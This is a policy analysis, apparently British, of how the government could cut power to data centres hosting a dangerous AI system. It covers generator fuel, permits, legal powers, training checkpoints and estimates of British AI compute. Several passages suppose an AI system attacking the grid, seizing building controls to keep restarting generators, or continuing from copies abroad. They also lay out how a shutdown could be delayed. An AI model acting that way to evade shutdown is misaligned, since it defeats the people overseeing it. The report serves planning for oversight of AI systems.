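At full power, each Avonmouth generator burns up to 689 litres of diesel an hour. The developer expects to put a tank of about 25,000 litres under each one, enough for about 36 hours at that rate.

Permit documents give the fuel storage at other English sites too. The figures for Didcot come from the Environment Agency's *Permit with introductory note* (2026). Those for Kao Data's campus at Harlow in Essex come from a separate decision, the Environment Agency's *Permitting Decisions- Bespoke Permit* (2026), and those for a site at Hayes in west London from the Environment Agency (2025). Applying Avonmouth's rate of fuel use to all four gives these rough estimates:

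| Site | Generators' combined fuel input | Fuel storage | Time at full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didcot | 925 MW | 2.43 million litres | 28 hours |
| Avonmouth | 233 MW | 0.80 million litres | 36 hours |
| Hayes | 283 MW | 1.49 million litres | 56 hours |
| Harlow | 152 MW | 0.92 million litres | 64 hours |

Fuel input is the energy going into the engines. Only about a third of it comes out as electricity, so Harlow's generators could produce roughly 50 MW.

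The estimates assume full tanks and every generator running at full load. Sites have spare generators and rarely draw their full capacity, so the fuel would usually last longer. At half load, it would last nearly twice as long.

The generators might fail before their fuel runs out. techUK, the industry's trade body, says data centre generators typically run for 6 to 12 hours a year. At Avonmouth, the longest routine test is six hours. A run of several days would be much more demanding, and staff would need to check oil and filters during it.

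### Refuelling and permit limits

After a day or two, a site needs tankers to deliver more diesel. Avonmouth's design has two refuelling bays. At Harlow, most generators have their own tanks, so drivers would have to split each delivery between tanks to keep all the engines running. During a long national power cut, data centres would also compete with hospitals and water companies for diesel.

Environmental permits limit how long the generators can run. The Didcot permit allows 500 hours of emergency use a year, or almost 21 days of continuous running. The hours count for the whole site as soon as one generator starts. The Harlow permit also has a 500-hour limit.

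*Data Centre FAQ* (Tee, 2022), a draft Environment Agency guide that the agency still uses, calls 500 hours an absolute limit for grid outages. But it also says that the agency can't practically limit how long a site runs during a blackout, and that officials should discuss extending or reducing the 500 hours with the operator. Sites usually have to notify the agency if an outage lasts more than 18 hours and could harm local air quality. For planning, the guide defines a long outage as 72 hours.

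The limits exist because diesel exhaust is bad for people nearby. The agency's modelling for Didcot found that running all the generators for 72 hours in the worst weather could push nitrogen dioxide above the legal standard. The agency considered this unlikely because the grid is reliable, but that reasoning wouldn't apply if the government had cut the site off on purpose.

It's also unclear whether the Didcot permit allows generators to run after a deliberate disconnection. It lets them power the site "in the event of a failure of supply from the National Grid" and during tests. The company would say its supply had failed, whatever the reason. The government could reply that a lawful disconnection isn't a failure, but the site could use up its fuel before anyone settled the argument. The agency's enforcement powers cover pollution and permit breaches, so they are poorly suited to stopping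 an AI system within hours.

The permits are more useful as a source of information, because officials could use the applications to list the generators and fuel tanks at most large data centres before any emergency. English sites need one if their generators' combined fuel input is 50 MW or more, which is enough to generate about 17 MW of electricity.

### Whether AI training halls have less backup

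There doesn't seem to be any published comparison of backup power at British AI training halls and ordinary cloud halls. But there is good reason to expect less at training halls. A training run can stop and resume later, unlike a bank's payment system, so an AI company might prefer to spend the money on more chips.

In November 2025, Microsoft said that a highly reliable grid supply at its AI site in Atlanta let it do without on-site generators and backup batteries for the AI chips. A British site built the same way would stop within seconds of a network operator opening the breakers.

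British permits, however, suggest that sites here will have full backup, although most don't specify what the servers will be used for. The developer at Avonmouth wants enough generators to suit a range of potential clients, and lists an AI management standard among those the site may follow. A landlord that doesn't yet know who its tenants will be has a strong reason to install full backup. Until officials have checked a particular site, they should probably assume that it can run without the grid.

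### Sites that run on gas

Standby diesel generators run only during grid failures and tests. A permanent gas plant runs all the time on piped fuel, so it has no tank to run dry. If it had a permit for continuous use, the 500-hour emergency limit wouldn't apply.

If a data centre gets all its power from its own gas engines and keeps a grid connection as backup, the engines would keep running when the network operator opened the breakers. Staff might notice only an alarm. The site would have lost its backup, which would matter if an engine later broke down. If the site had no grid connection, the network operator would have nothing to switch off.

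Britain may not yet have any data centres that use gas as their main source of power. Vickers (2026), in *Why Gas-Powered Data Centres Could Soon Be Coming To Britain*, reports that Global Energy Monitor, a research group, knew of none in the UK. But Cadent, which runs local gas networks, had signed nine connection agreements with data centres in a year and expected gas to start flowing to some of them within months. It's unclear whether any of them will rely on gas alone. Eight developers had also asked National Gas, which runs the long-distance pipelines, about connecting. National Gas understood that they might use gas as their only source of power at first, then keep it as backup once they got a grid connection.

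The main attraction of a gas connection is speed. *The Energy Nexus* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, says a gas connection typically takes 6 to 24 months, while an electricity grid connection can take up to 15 years. It counts about 46 data centre applications to the gas networks, seven of which have secured connections totalling 15.4 terawatt-hours. If that is the gas those seven sites could burn in a year, and their engines turned 40% of it into electricity, they could supply about 700 MW continuously.

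A data centre can also depend on a neighbouring power plant. At Avonmouth, a waste-burning plant next door is due to supply up to 80% of the data centre's electricity through a direct wire until the site gets its full grid connection, which the developer expects in late 2027 or early 2028. During that period, a network operator could cut off only the remaining 20% or so, which the data centre's diesel generators could replace. If the grid connection is late, the developer may add gas fuel cells, which make electricity without burning the gas. SLR Consulting reports that the Environment Agency doesn't count these as combustion plant, so the usual permit limits on generators wouldn't apply to them.

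### Stopping the generators as well

The minister could not turn off a site with its own power by directing the network operator alone. The quickest step would be to order whoever runs the generators to stop them. Section 96 may not cover a company that generates only for itself, but section 34 of the Electricity Act probably would if the plant was large enough. Section 34 doesn't cover plants that burn waste, so at Avonmouth the minister would have to use section 96 against the plant's owner, Viridor, which supplies power to another company.

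Stopping fuel deliveries is slower. Under the Energy Act 1976, the minister could ban sales of diesel to the site once an Order in Council was in force. But the site could still burn the diesel already in its tanks, so a ban that began on the day of the disconnection might make no difference for two days.

A data centre stores hardly any gas, so its engines would stop very soon after the gas company closed the valve outside the site. The operator of a data centre in Slough preferred diesel for backup power because an interruption to the gas supply would have left the site with no emergency generation (Environment Agency, 2023). A gas-powered site is therefore harder to stop through the electricity network than an ordinary one, but easier to stop through its fuel supply.

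Section 96 doesn't cover gas network companies, so the minister would probably need the 1976 Act to have a site's gas valve closed. Cutting off all power to a site with gas engines, a grid connection and diesel backup would require action on all three. If the minister closed the gas valve first, the site would switch to the grid. If the network operator then opened the breakers, the diesel generators would start.

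If the company refused to turn off its generators, officials would need engineers on site to do it by hand. They might also need engineers there if an AI system had taken over the building's controls and kept restarting the generators.

### What happens to a training run

A training run regularly saves its progress as a checkpoint, a set of files containing the model's parameters, the running averages that the training method keeps for each parameter, and a record of how far the run has got through its data. An operator can restart the run from that point by loading the files onto the chips. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, note that this lets an operator slow down or suspend training without spoiling the result.

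If the power fails without warning, a training run loses the work done since its last checkpoint. A run that saves every hour would lose half an hour's work on average. It might lose much less if the batteries worked, because the software could save again before they ran out. If the generators worked, the run would lose nothing until the fuel ran out.

Those extra hours also give the company time to send the model abroad. A finished model made up of a trillion two-byte numbers takes up 2 terabytes, and a checkpoint with everything needed to continue training might take up about 14 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the model would take about 27 minutes to copy and the checkpoint about three hours. A careful company would already keep recent checkpoints at a second site in case of fire.

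The site's internet equipment normally has backup power too, so cutting the grid supply wouldn't cut the data connection. A minister who wanted to keep a dangerous model in Britain would need to have the site's data links cut before or when the power went off.

A company with the files abroad still needs somewhere to continue the run. A large run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and few companies leave that many idle. The company might have to pause other work or wait weeks for space. So a long disconnection could delay a training run considerably, even though it destroys very little of the work already done.

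### Moving users to other sites

A company can move users of a finished model to another site much faster than it can move a training run. It usually runs copies of the model at several sites, and a system called a load balancer routes each request to one of them. If one site stops responding, the load balancer sends new requests to the others. Users might notice an error or a slower reply.

Williams and colleagues describe a test of this in the United States. When winter demand for electricity was high, the software moved 10% of the live requests at a data centre in Virginia to another in Illinois. Both sites were already running the same model, so only the requests had to move.

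Moving all the requests is harder, because the other sites need enough spare chips. Moving work out of Britain can also face legal obstacles. Some customers need their data to stay in the country, which Lonsdale-Smith and Moses-Gair give as one reason Amazon and Microsoft run data centres here. A disconnection could therefore hurt customers like the NHS more than the people using a dangerous model.

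An AI agent could also continue its task after the servers it was running on shut down. Any work held only in their memory would be lost, but a copy of the model in another country could take over if the agent's instructions and notes were stored elsewhere.

### Cutting power on request

A data centre can also reduce its own demand, which is less disruptive than a disconnection and needs no switching on the grid. Several recent trials have tested this using software from Emerald AI. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes the first, in Phoenix, Arizona. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists later trials in Chicago, Virginia, Portland and London.

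The London trial ran for five days in December 2025 at a data centre owned by the cloud company Nebius. It used 96 NVIDIA chips that together drew about 130 kW. The chips were training and fine-tuning models and processing batches of requests. New jobs kept starting, and the power software was not given their schedule in advance. National Grid and EPRI, an American research institute, sent instructions based on past events, including a lightning strike in 2019 and a surge in demand during a televised football match. Some instructions came with a few minutes' notice and others with none.

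The software cut power by limiting how much each chip could draw and by pausing or delaying less important jobs. In the lightning test, demand fell by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests it fell by 40% in about a minute, and the site held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. The most important jobs kept running at close to full speed.

The software met all of its more than 200 power targets. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* (2026) describes these as more than 200 simulated grid events, while Williams and colleagues count 22 events, each of which could include several targets.

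This is good evidence that the method works on a small scale. A 50 MW site would be almost 400 times larger, with far more cooling equipment to manage. Emerald AI's staff wrote much of the paper, and National Grid's investment arm owns part of the company. National Grid suggests that AI data centres could free up more than 2 GW when needed, out of over 6 GW expected by 2030, but nobody has shown this at close to that scale.

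In a shortage, reducing data centres' demand is better than a blackout. If they cut demand by 40% for an evening, network operators could keep the power on in more homes. This could also give NESO the gradual drop in demand it would want before a planned disconnection.

It would be much less useful against a dangerous model, because the software protects the jobs that the company considers most important, and a frontier training run would probably be among them. A 40% cut might pause everything else in the building and leave that run almost untouched.

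### An example: a 50 MW site with 48 hours of fuel

A data centre might draw a constant 50 MW, half for a training run and half for answering users' requests. At Avonmouth's rate of fuel use, its generators would burn about 14,200 litres an hour, or about 680,000 litres in 48 hours. Harlow has more fuel than that for generators of about the same total size.

First, suppose the site loses its grid supply for three hours in a rota disconnection. The batteries take over, the generators start, and the site burns about 43,000 litres of fuel, or 6% of its store. Neither the training run nor the service to users is interrupted. Demand on the grid falls by 150 megawatt-hours, the full saving intended from the disconnection.

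At four hours of cuts a day, the average at level 3 of the government's rota, the site's fuel would last 12 days without a delivery. With deliveries, the site could continue for 125 days before using up the 500 hours allowed by a typical permit.

If the generators failed to start, the site would lose power once the batteries ran out. The training run would lose three hours, plus the time to restart it and repeat any unsaved work, so perhaps four or five hours in total. Any other sites with spare capacity would serve the site's users.

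If the minister has the site disconnected indefinitely but does nothing about its generators or fuel, the site can run as normal on diesel for 48 hours. An AI system there that was attacking the grid could continue during that time. The company could make the fuel last 80 hours by cutting demand to 30 MW, perhaps by moving most of its users elsewhere while continuing the training run.

The site could run much longer if it received about 340,000 litres of fuel a day, which is nine to ten large tankers carrying 36,000 litres each. Reaching the 500-hour limit would take almost 180 tanker loads on top of the fuel it started with. That would be expensive and conspicuous, but possible if the company had good contracts and the roads were open.

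If no fuel tankers came, the site would shut down after two days. The training run would stop with its latest checkpoint intact, and the company would lose the use of the chips until the power returned. The run might lose only a few days if the company found equivalent chips abroad, but otherwise it would stay paused. Most users would move to other sites, except those whose data had to stay in Britain. Any copies of the model already running abroad would be unaffected.

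If the minister also got the generators turned off when the grid supply stopped, the site would lose power within minutes. The training run would lose at most the work since its last checkpoint, but an attack that depended on those servers would stop two days sooner.

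## How much frontier AI compute runs on the British grid now

There doesn't seem to be an official count of the AI chips in British data centres. The Office for National Statistics notes that there isn't even a regularly updated official source on data centres in general. Estimates of frontier AI compute therefore have to start from electricity use, company announcements and independent research, which don't always agree.

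### What 2 GW of data centres draws

UK data centres have about 2 GW of capacity and use around 2.5% of the country's electricity, according to Clark and colleagues. At full capacity all year, they would use 17.5 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a million megawatt-hours). Customers in Great Britain took 249.2 TWh from the grid in 2024, according to Shah (2026) in *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain, 2020*. 2.5% of that is 6.2 TWh, or an average of about 0.7 GW. On these figures, data centres draw about 35% of their capacity on average. Using a broader measure of consumption that includes Northern Ireland and the power factories generate for themselves would raise that percentage somewhat, but probably not above 50%.

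Data centres draw much less than their capacity partly because they fill up slowly. NESO told a parliamentary committee that demand at a new site takes seven years on average to build up, and that larger sites may never use their full connection capacity. Operators also keep spare capacity for busy periods and equipment failures.

Shah's own figure for data centres is lower, at 4.5 TWh or 2%. Shah, who works on statistics at the energy department, matched electricity meters to 242 data centres by hand, because automatic matching can fail when a campus has several entrances or an address is out of date. The figure excludes enterprise data centres, which organisations run for themselves.

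NESO had estimated 7.6 TWh for 2023, while Shah's meter data showed 4.1 TWh. NESO assumed how much of their capacity the sites used, so the meter data is better evidence for the sites it covers. The International Data Centre Authority, a think tank, puts data centres' share of UK electricity at roughly 6%, according to IET's *UK and US data centres now consume around 6% of national electricity*. That is three times the metered share, and enterprise sites are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

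If every data centre in Britain lost its grid supply at once, network operators would probably shed 0.5 to 0.9 GW of demand on a typical day, not 2 GW. Most of that would be in London and the South East, which account for 77% of the electricity that Shah measured. Slough alone accounts for 29%, and data centres use almost two-thirds of the grid electricity consumed there.

Estimates of capacity also vary. Oxford Economics' *The UK's data centre boom* gives 2.9 GW, counting only the power available to computers. The UK Government has used 1.8 GW on the same basis. Most of the capacity isn't for AI on any of these estimates, so the differences matter less.

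### How much of the capacity is for AI

The highest official estimate of AI's share comes from modelling by the consultancy McKinsey, which the science department published as evidence for its *UK Compute Roadmap* (DSIT, 2025). McKinsey estimated that AI accounted for a third of the UK's 1.8 GW of computing demand in 2024, and projected 0.7 GW of AI capacity in 2026, alongside 1.4 GW for everything else.

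So even on this estimate, two-thirds of the capacity is used for other work. NESO described the country's data centres in 2025 as "mainly for traditional services such as banking" (quoted in BeBeez's *UK grid operator high uncertainty on data center growth makes forecasting hard*).

McKinsey's AI figure, a third of 1.8 GW or 0.6 GW, is also hard to reconcile with Shah's meter data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware worldwide, says large AI data centres typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity. At that rate, 0.6 GW of AI hardware would have drawn about 0.4 to 0.5 GW, excluding cooling. But all the data centres Shah measured together averaged only about 0.5 GW in 2024, including cooling. AI would have used nearly all of that, leaving almost nothing for banks, shops and ordinary websites. There was probably less AI hardware than assumed in the model, though much of it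 may instead have been idle.

McKinsey's definition of AI is also broad. Besides frontier AI compute, it covers small models that a hospital or retailer might train and other work on AI chips that has nothing to do with chatbots or agents.

NESO says the average data centre in Great Britain had a capacity of 12 MW in 2025, and that almost all were on distribution networks. An AI company can easily run copies of a finished model in a 12 MW data centre, but the largest training runs need far more power.

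### AI sites that were running in late 2026

The best-documented AI machines in Britain are public ones. The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the University of Cambridge runs Dawn, which has 1,024 Intel chips. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an online map, lists Isambard-AI at 21 exaflops and Dawn at one. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, measured here at the low precision that AI uses. DSIT puts the machines' combined power at less than 10 MW.

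It's harder to find out what is running at commercial AI clouds, which buy AI chips and rent them out. Nscale, a British one, had 50,000 active chips at seven sites by mid-November 2026, twice as many as at the end of August. The figure comes from the company's share prospectus, as reported by the Russian news site ServerNews in *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026).

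Many of those chips are probably abroad. Nscale's largest deal with Microsoft, for about 200,000 chips, covers sites in the United States, Portugal and Norway, according to The Next Web's *BT, Nscale, and Nvidia announce UK sovereign AI partnership*. Nscale's biggest planned British site, at Loughton in Essex, may not have enough power until the 2030s (Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026)).

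OpenAI had planned to start using 8,000 of Nscale's chips in Britain in early 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Nscale outlines major UK AI infra commitment with partners*. It's unclear whether it did.

Nebius was running AI chips in London by December 2025, when its data centre hosted the trial of cutting power on request. The 96 chips in the trial were probably a small part of the site. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* describes three further Nebius deployments that should total 65 MW in 2027. Nebius says this capacity will support inference, which means running finished models (ITPro's *Nvidia touts its contribution to UK sovereign AI plans*).

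CoreWeave, an American AI cloud company, announced in January 2025 that it had opened two British sites, in Crawley and London Docklands. NVIDIA says CoreWeave is now also building in the government's AI Growth Zones.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon may well have more AI chips in Britain than all of these companies put together. Along with Meta and Oracle, they hold about 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, but how much of it is in Britain isn't established. Google's recent British investment includes a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London. ITPro's *Can the UK achieve AI sovereignty?* predicts that much of the hardware from such investments will be available only to the cloud companies' own customers. A cloud campus can have a few halls of AI chips among many of ordinary servers.

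Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on a database of European AI data centres, assumes that general-purpose cloud and co-location sites hold only a small share of Europe's AI capacity. That may be true of Europe as a whole, where companies have built large dedicated AI sites in the Nordic countries. The assumption is riskier for Britain, which has few dedicated AI sites and a lot of cloud capacity.

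| Operator and place | Status in late 2026 | Power | Chips | Main users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Bristol: Isambard-AI | Running | Under 10 MW, including Dawn | 5,448 Nvidia | Researchers | DSIT; *UK public-sector AI compute* |
| University of Cambridge: Dawn | Running | Included above | 1,024 Intel | Researchers | DSIT; *UK public-sector AI compute* |
| Nscale: British sites | Unclear how much is running; Loughton delayed | Undisclosed | Some of 50,000 worldwide | Cloud customers | ServerNews; Euronews |
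| Nebius: London area | Running, with more planned | 65 MW from new sites in 2027 | At least 96 in 2025 | Businesses running finished models | NVIDIA; ITPro |
| CoreWeave: Crawley and London Docklands | Running, with more under construction elsewhere | Not established | Not established | Cloud customers | NVIDIA, for the construction |
| Google, Microsoft and Amazon: Waltham Cross and other cloud sites | Cloud services running; AI share not established | Not established | Not established | Cloud customers | ITPro; The Next Web |

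Published lists can overstate how much AI capacity Britain has running. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, by TRG Datacenters, lists six AI clusters in the UK with a total capacity of 99 MW. But it also lists 6,400 MW for the United Arab Emirates, far more than was running there in 2025, so its totals appear to include sites that companies had only announced.

### Turning megawatts into chips

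Where a company gives a site's power but not its chips, or the reverse, a simple formula connects the two:

number of chips = site power ÷ (power usage effectiveness × server power per chip)

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power a whole site draws divided by the power its computers draw. Most of the difference is cooling. Epoch AI assumes a PUE at peak of about 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence about a site (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). Server power per chip is the power of a whole server divided by the number of AI chips in it, so it includes the memory, ordinary processors and networking that each AI chip needs.

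Many data centres installed Nvidia's GB300 chip in 2026. A rack of 72 draws roughly 135 kW, or about 1.9 kW per chip. For a 50 MW site with a PUE of 1.2, the formula gives:

50,000 kW ÷ (1.2 × 1.9 kW) ≈ 21,900 chips

With a PUE of 1.4, the answer is about 18,800.

Nscale's own numbers are close to the formula's result of 2.3 kW per chip at a PUE of 1.2. It planned to put 23,040 GB300 chips in the 50 MW Loughton site, or 2.2 kW of site capacity per chip. At the end of August 2026 it had about 25,000 chips at five sites with a combined 55 MW, which is also 2.2 kW per chip.

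Chips differ a lot in speed, so researchers often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022 (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). Epoch AI's figures for two of the largest American sites with recent Nvidia chips work out at about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt used for computing. A 50 MW site has 36 to 42 MW left for computing after cooling, so with similar hardware it would have roughly 43,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents.

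The same site would hold around 32,000 actual H100s, assuming about 1.3 kW each and a PUE of 1.2. An old site and a new one can therefore look the same to a network operator even when one does 50% more computation than the other.

The formula gives a maximum because it assumes the site is full, every server is for AI, and the operator keeps no power in reserve. DSIT uses a cruder rule, that 1 GW can run about a million high-end chips, which leaves out the power used by cooling and the rest of the server. For GB300s, the formula gives about 440,000 chips per GW.

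In September 2025, Nvidia said its partners would install 120,000 of its Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, in the UK by the end of 2026. Those chips would need about 270 MW. ITPro's *UK to host largest European GPU cluster* reports that Nscale was to supply 60,000 of them. By mid-November 2026, Nscale had fewer than 60,000 active chips worldwide, so it will almost certainly miss its British target. At 2.2 kW each, all its active chips would need about 110 MW, and its British sites presumably use only a fraction of that.

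### How Britain compares with the rest of the world

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, is the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI estimates its computing power at 1,246 MW and its performance at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Isambard-AI, Britain's best-documented AI machine, uses chips that are each about as fast as an H100, so Colossus 2 has roughly 270 times its performance. A new 50 MW site would have about 3% of the performance of Colossus 2.

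With a typical allowance for cooling, Colossus 2 would need around 1,600 MW in total, about 80% of the combined capacity of all UK data centres. It is also growing quickly, as Epoch AI put its computing power at 946 MW in early November 2026 and the later estimate is 300 MW higher. These figures have a wide margin of error because Epoch AI bases them on satellite images, permits and company statements. It says about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size would hardly affect the comparison with Britain.

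Britain's share of the world's AI compute is considerably smaller than the figure of about 3% sometimes quoted for its share of all computing power. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) uses the 3% figure, which covers the country's 1.8 GW of data centres of all kinds. The institute adds that much of that capacity isn't optimised for AI.

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The other 18% or so is spread across the rest of the world, including the Gulf states, Japan, India and all of Europe. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share at about 5%, most of it in the Nordic countries. On these figures, Britain shares less than 2.5% of the world total with France, Germany, Spain and the rest of non-Nordic Europe.

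Power capacity gives a rough estimate of Britain's own share of world AI compute. Europe 2031 puts world AI capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, growing around 2.2-fold a year, which would bring it to about 60 GW by December. If Britain had 200 MW of AI compute of all kinds, its share would then be about 0.3%. Even with McKinsey's figure of 0.7 GW, it would be only a little over 1%.

McKinsey's figure also looks high by this comparison. Europe 2031 projects that the AI sites in its database will reach about 2 GW across Europe by the end of 2026. If most of that is in the Nordic countries, the rest of Europe would have less than 1 GW, and Britain is unlikely to account for 0.7 GW of it. Both figures could be right if British cloud sites had many AI chips that the database misses, but Shah's meter readings make that less plausible.

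### Where companies train their largest models

Nearly all of the biggest known AI sites are in the United States, and several are used mainly by one AI company. OpenAI uses Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, and Anthropic uses Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana. Meta has its own site in Ohio, and Microsoft has one in Atlanta. Epoch AI also links Google DeepMind to a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, which held the record for computing capacity in August 2024. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

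Few places in the world have enough chips for the largest training runs, and no British site is known to be among them. This doesn't prove where any particular model was trained, because a large data centre can do many jobs at once and companies often don't say where they train.

Poleg, in *Frontier training power draw*, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the largest training run up to August 2026 drew more than 100 MW, about twenty times as much as the run that produced GPT-3 in 2020. The largest run's draw is more than eight times the capacity of an average British data centre. A big cloud campus might have a large enough grid connection for such a run, but its owner would have to fill much of the campus with AI chips, which would be hard to keep quiet.

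A British university could, in principle, use Isambard-AI to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 today. Outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Training usually needs more precise arithmetic than Isambard-AI's 21-exaflop figure assumes, and at that precision the machine's peak is about 5.4 exaflops. If one team had the whole machine and used it at 40% of that lower peak, it could match GPT-4's training run in about three and a half months. A run 25 times larger, roughly the frontier in 2025, would take about seven years.

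There seems to be no public record of a frontier training run in Britain, but on its own this is weak evidence that none has happened, because companies disclose so little. Google has also trained single models across several data centres, so a British site could have contributed to a run without hosting all of it. Google would have had little reason to use a site across the Atlantic, though, when it had far larger ones close together in America.

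Cost is one reason to train elsewhere. DSIT estimates that running a large data centre costs about 13% more in London than in Virginia, and about 12% more than in Norway or Spain. It also says British power cost around four times as much as American power in 2023, and that a British project takes over two years longer to complete. Training doesn't need to happen near users, because nobody is waiting for an instant reply. DSIT's forecast of British computing demand therefore leaves out any significant growth in frontier training.

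Researchers do train smaller models in Britain. University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital developed RETFound, a model that helps diagnose eye disease. DSIT says training it took a month on 8 to 16 chips and estimates that this used no more than 4,600 kilowatt-hours. A frontier training run drawing 100 MW uses that much in less than three minutes.

Cloud companies almost certainly run copies of finished frontier models in Britain, for customers who need fast replies or have to keep their data in the country. The number of chips involved isn't public.

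### Staff in London and chips in Nebraska

AI companies can have a large presence in Britain without running much frontier compute here. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, but an engineer in London can start, monitor and stop a training run on another continent over the internet. If a network operator cut off the power to Google DeepMind's offices, the chips in America would keep running.

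Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models, but the figures are grouped by the developer's country, not the location of the chips. If a British company trained a model in Texas, the training would count as British.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many AI supercomputers are available remotely, so a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it. A direction under section 96 depends on where the chips are, so a minister could have the power cut to an AI system in a Slough data centre even if all its users were abroad.

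### An estimate for late 2026

Britain probably has between 50 and 500 MW of AI compute of all kinds in operation, and a reasonable central guess is 200 MW. The range is roughly 0.1% to 0.8% of the world's AI compute. The low end is 10 MW for the public machines plus only 40 MW for all commercial clouds, which would be surprisingly little with Google, Microsoft and Amazon included. The high end is about equal to the average draw of all the data centres that Shah measured in 2024, so it's plausible only if AI has grown very quickly since then.

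Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to companies other than the frontier labs and to other kinds of work. If the same is true in Britain, frontier AI compute on the British grid is somewhere between 20 and 250 MW, with a central guess of about 80 MW. Depending on the age of the chips, 80 MW would be about 50,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents, or around 3% to 5% of Colossus 2.

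This range is a judgement, with perhaps a 75% chance of containing the true figure. The biggest source of error is the number of AI chips that cloud companies have in Britain. If Microsoft alone disclosed its number, the range might shrink by half. It is much more certain that nearly all of this compute runs finished models and that nobody is training one of the world's largest models entirely in Britain; the chance that this is wrong is probably below 5%.

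## AI Growth Zones and other planned capacity

Britain probably has about 200 MW of AI compute in operation, so cutting all of it off would reduce the world's supply only slightly. The government wants several gigawatts by 2030. If companies build even half of that and run it from the grid, network operators will be able to cut off far more AI compute than they can today.

### What designation requires and gives

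An AI Growth Zone is a place where the government wants companies to build large AI data centres. Each zone must be able to support more than 500 MW of them, according to Clark and colleagues. Electric Insights' *AI and data centres push up Britain’s electricity demand* describes the zones as areas with good grid connections, reliable low-carbon power and cities nearby. Ministers have designated five, but designation doesn't oblige anyone to build there.

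The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) lists what developers get:

- **Grid capacity.** Projects in a zone get priority for capacity that other projects give up, and the government can have capacity held for them at a particular connection point. They also get engineering help with delays.
- **Cheaper electricity.** From April 2027, a 500 MW data centre could save up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East.
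- **Planning help.** Ministers can protect land in England for future data centres and take over planning applications from local councils.

The department estimated that these measures would bring power to a site up to five years sooner and save a 500 MW data centre up to £80 million a year. At the Scottish discount, saving £80 million implies an average draw of about 380 MW, or 76% of capacity, compared with around 35% for British data centres today. If the new sites do average 76%, disconnecting one would remove about twice as much demand as disconnecting the same capacity today.

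The policy gives ministers no new way to reduce a zone's power supply. Designation also doesn't change who holds a licence, so section 96 applies in a growth zone as it does elsewhere.

Large dedicated sites would also be easier to disconnect than most of today's AI hardware, which is probably spread among ordinary servers in cloud data centres. A network operator could cut power to a 500 MW AI campus without also cutting off servers that a bank relies on.

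### The five zones

In January 2025, ministers named Culham, in Oxfordshire, as the first zone. The site houses the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and its large grid connection once served a fusion experiment. The plan was to start with 100 MW and grow to 500 MW, with a private company as partner.

The North East England zone followed in September 2025 and has two main sites. QTS, a data centre company owned by the investment firm Blackstone, plans a £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland. Clark and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the campus could house up to 10 data centres and should create 400 permanent jobs on site. The other site, Cobalt Park near Newcastle, was meant to host part of OpenAI's Stargate UK.

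The North Wales zone covers sites in Anglesey and Gwynedd. Ministers announced it in November 2025, at about the same time as plans for small nuclear reactors at Wylfa, on Anglesey. Those reactors are unlikely to produce power before the mid-2030s, so a data centre that opened in 2030 would need another source.

The South Wales zone includes several sites between Newport and Bridgend. The best known is a former Ford engine factory where Vantage, an American developer, plans a large campus. Grid power can be hard to get in the area. For example, the developer Curtis Hall wants to run a campus in Cardiff from a temporary 49.9 MW gas plant, just under the size that would need the Welsh Government's approval, according to DCD's *Curtis Hall proposes temporary 49.9MW gas power plant*. It's unclear whether that campus is part of the zone.

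Lanarkshire, in central Scotland, became the fifth zone in January 2026. The Scottish company DataVita is developing it with CoreWeave and has talked of 500 MW. Its plans include wind and solar power delivered over private wires. The legal position here could be the most complicated of any zone, because section 96 doesn't cover a company whose only exemption is for distributing electricity. The site would presumably still need the grid when the wind dropped.

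None of the five seems to have a large new AI data centre in full operation yet, and connection dates are a weak guide to when that will change. According to *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), Ofgem reported in February that 210 of the 340 grid projects with a protected date would have their date or connection point changed. Those were projects of every kind, not just data centres, but they were the furthest along.

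Even if all five zones reached 500 MW by 2030, they would supply only 2.5 GW.

### Loughton and Stargate UK

Nscale's site at Loughton in Essex, which is outside the growth zones, is the best test so far of whether announced AI capacity arrives on time. Nscale planned to install chips for Microsoft at the 50 MW site in early 2027. By October 2026, the project faced years of delay because it couldn't get enough power from the grid (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*).

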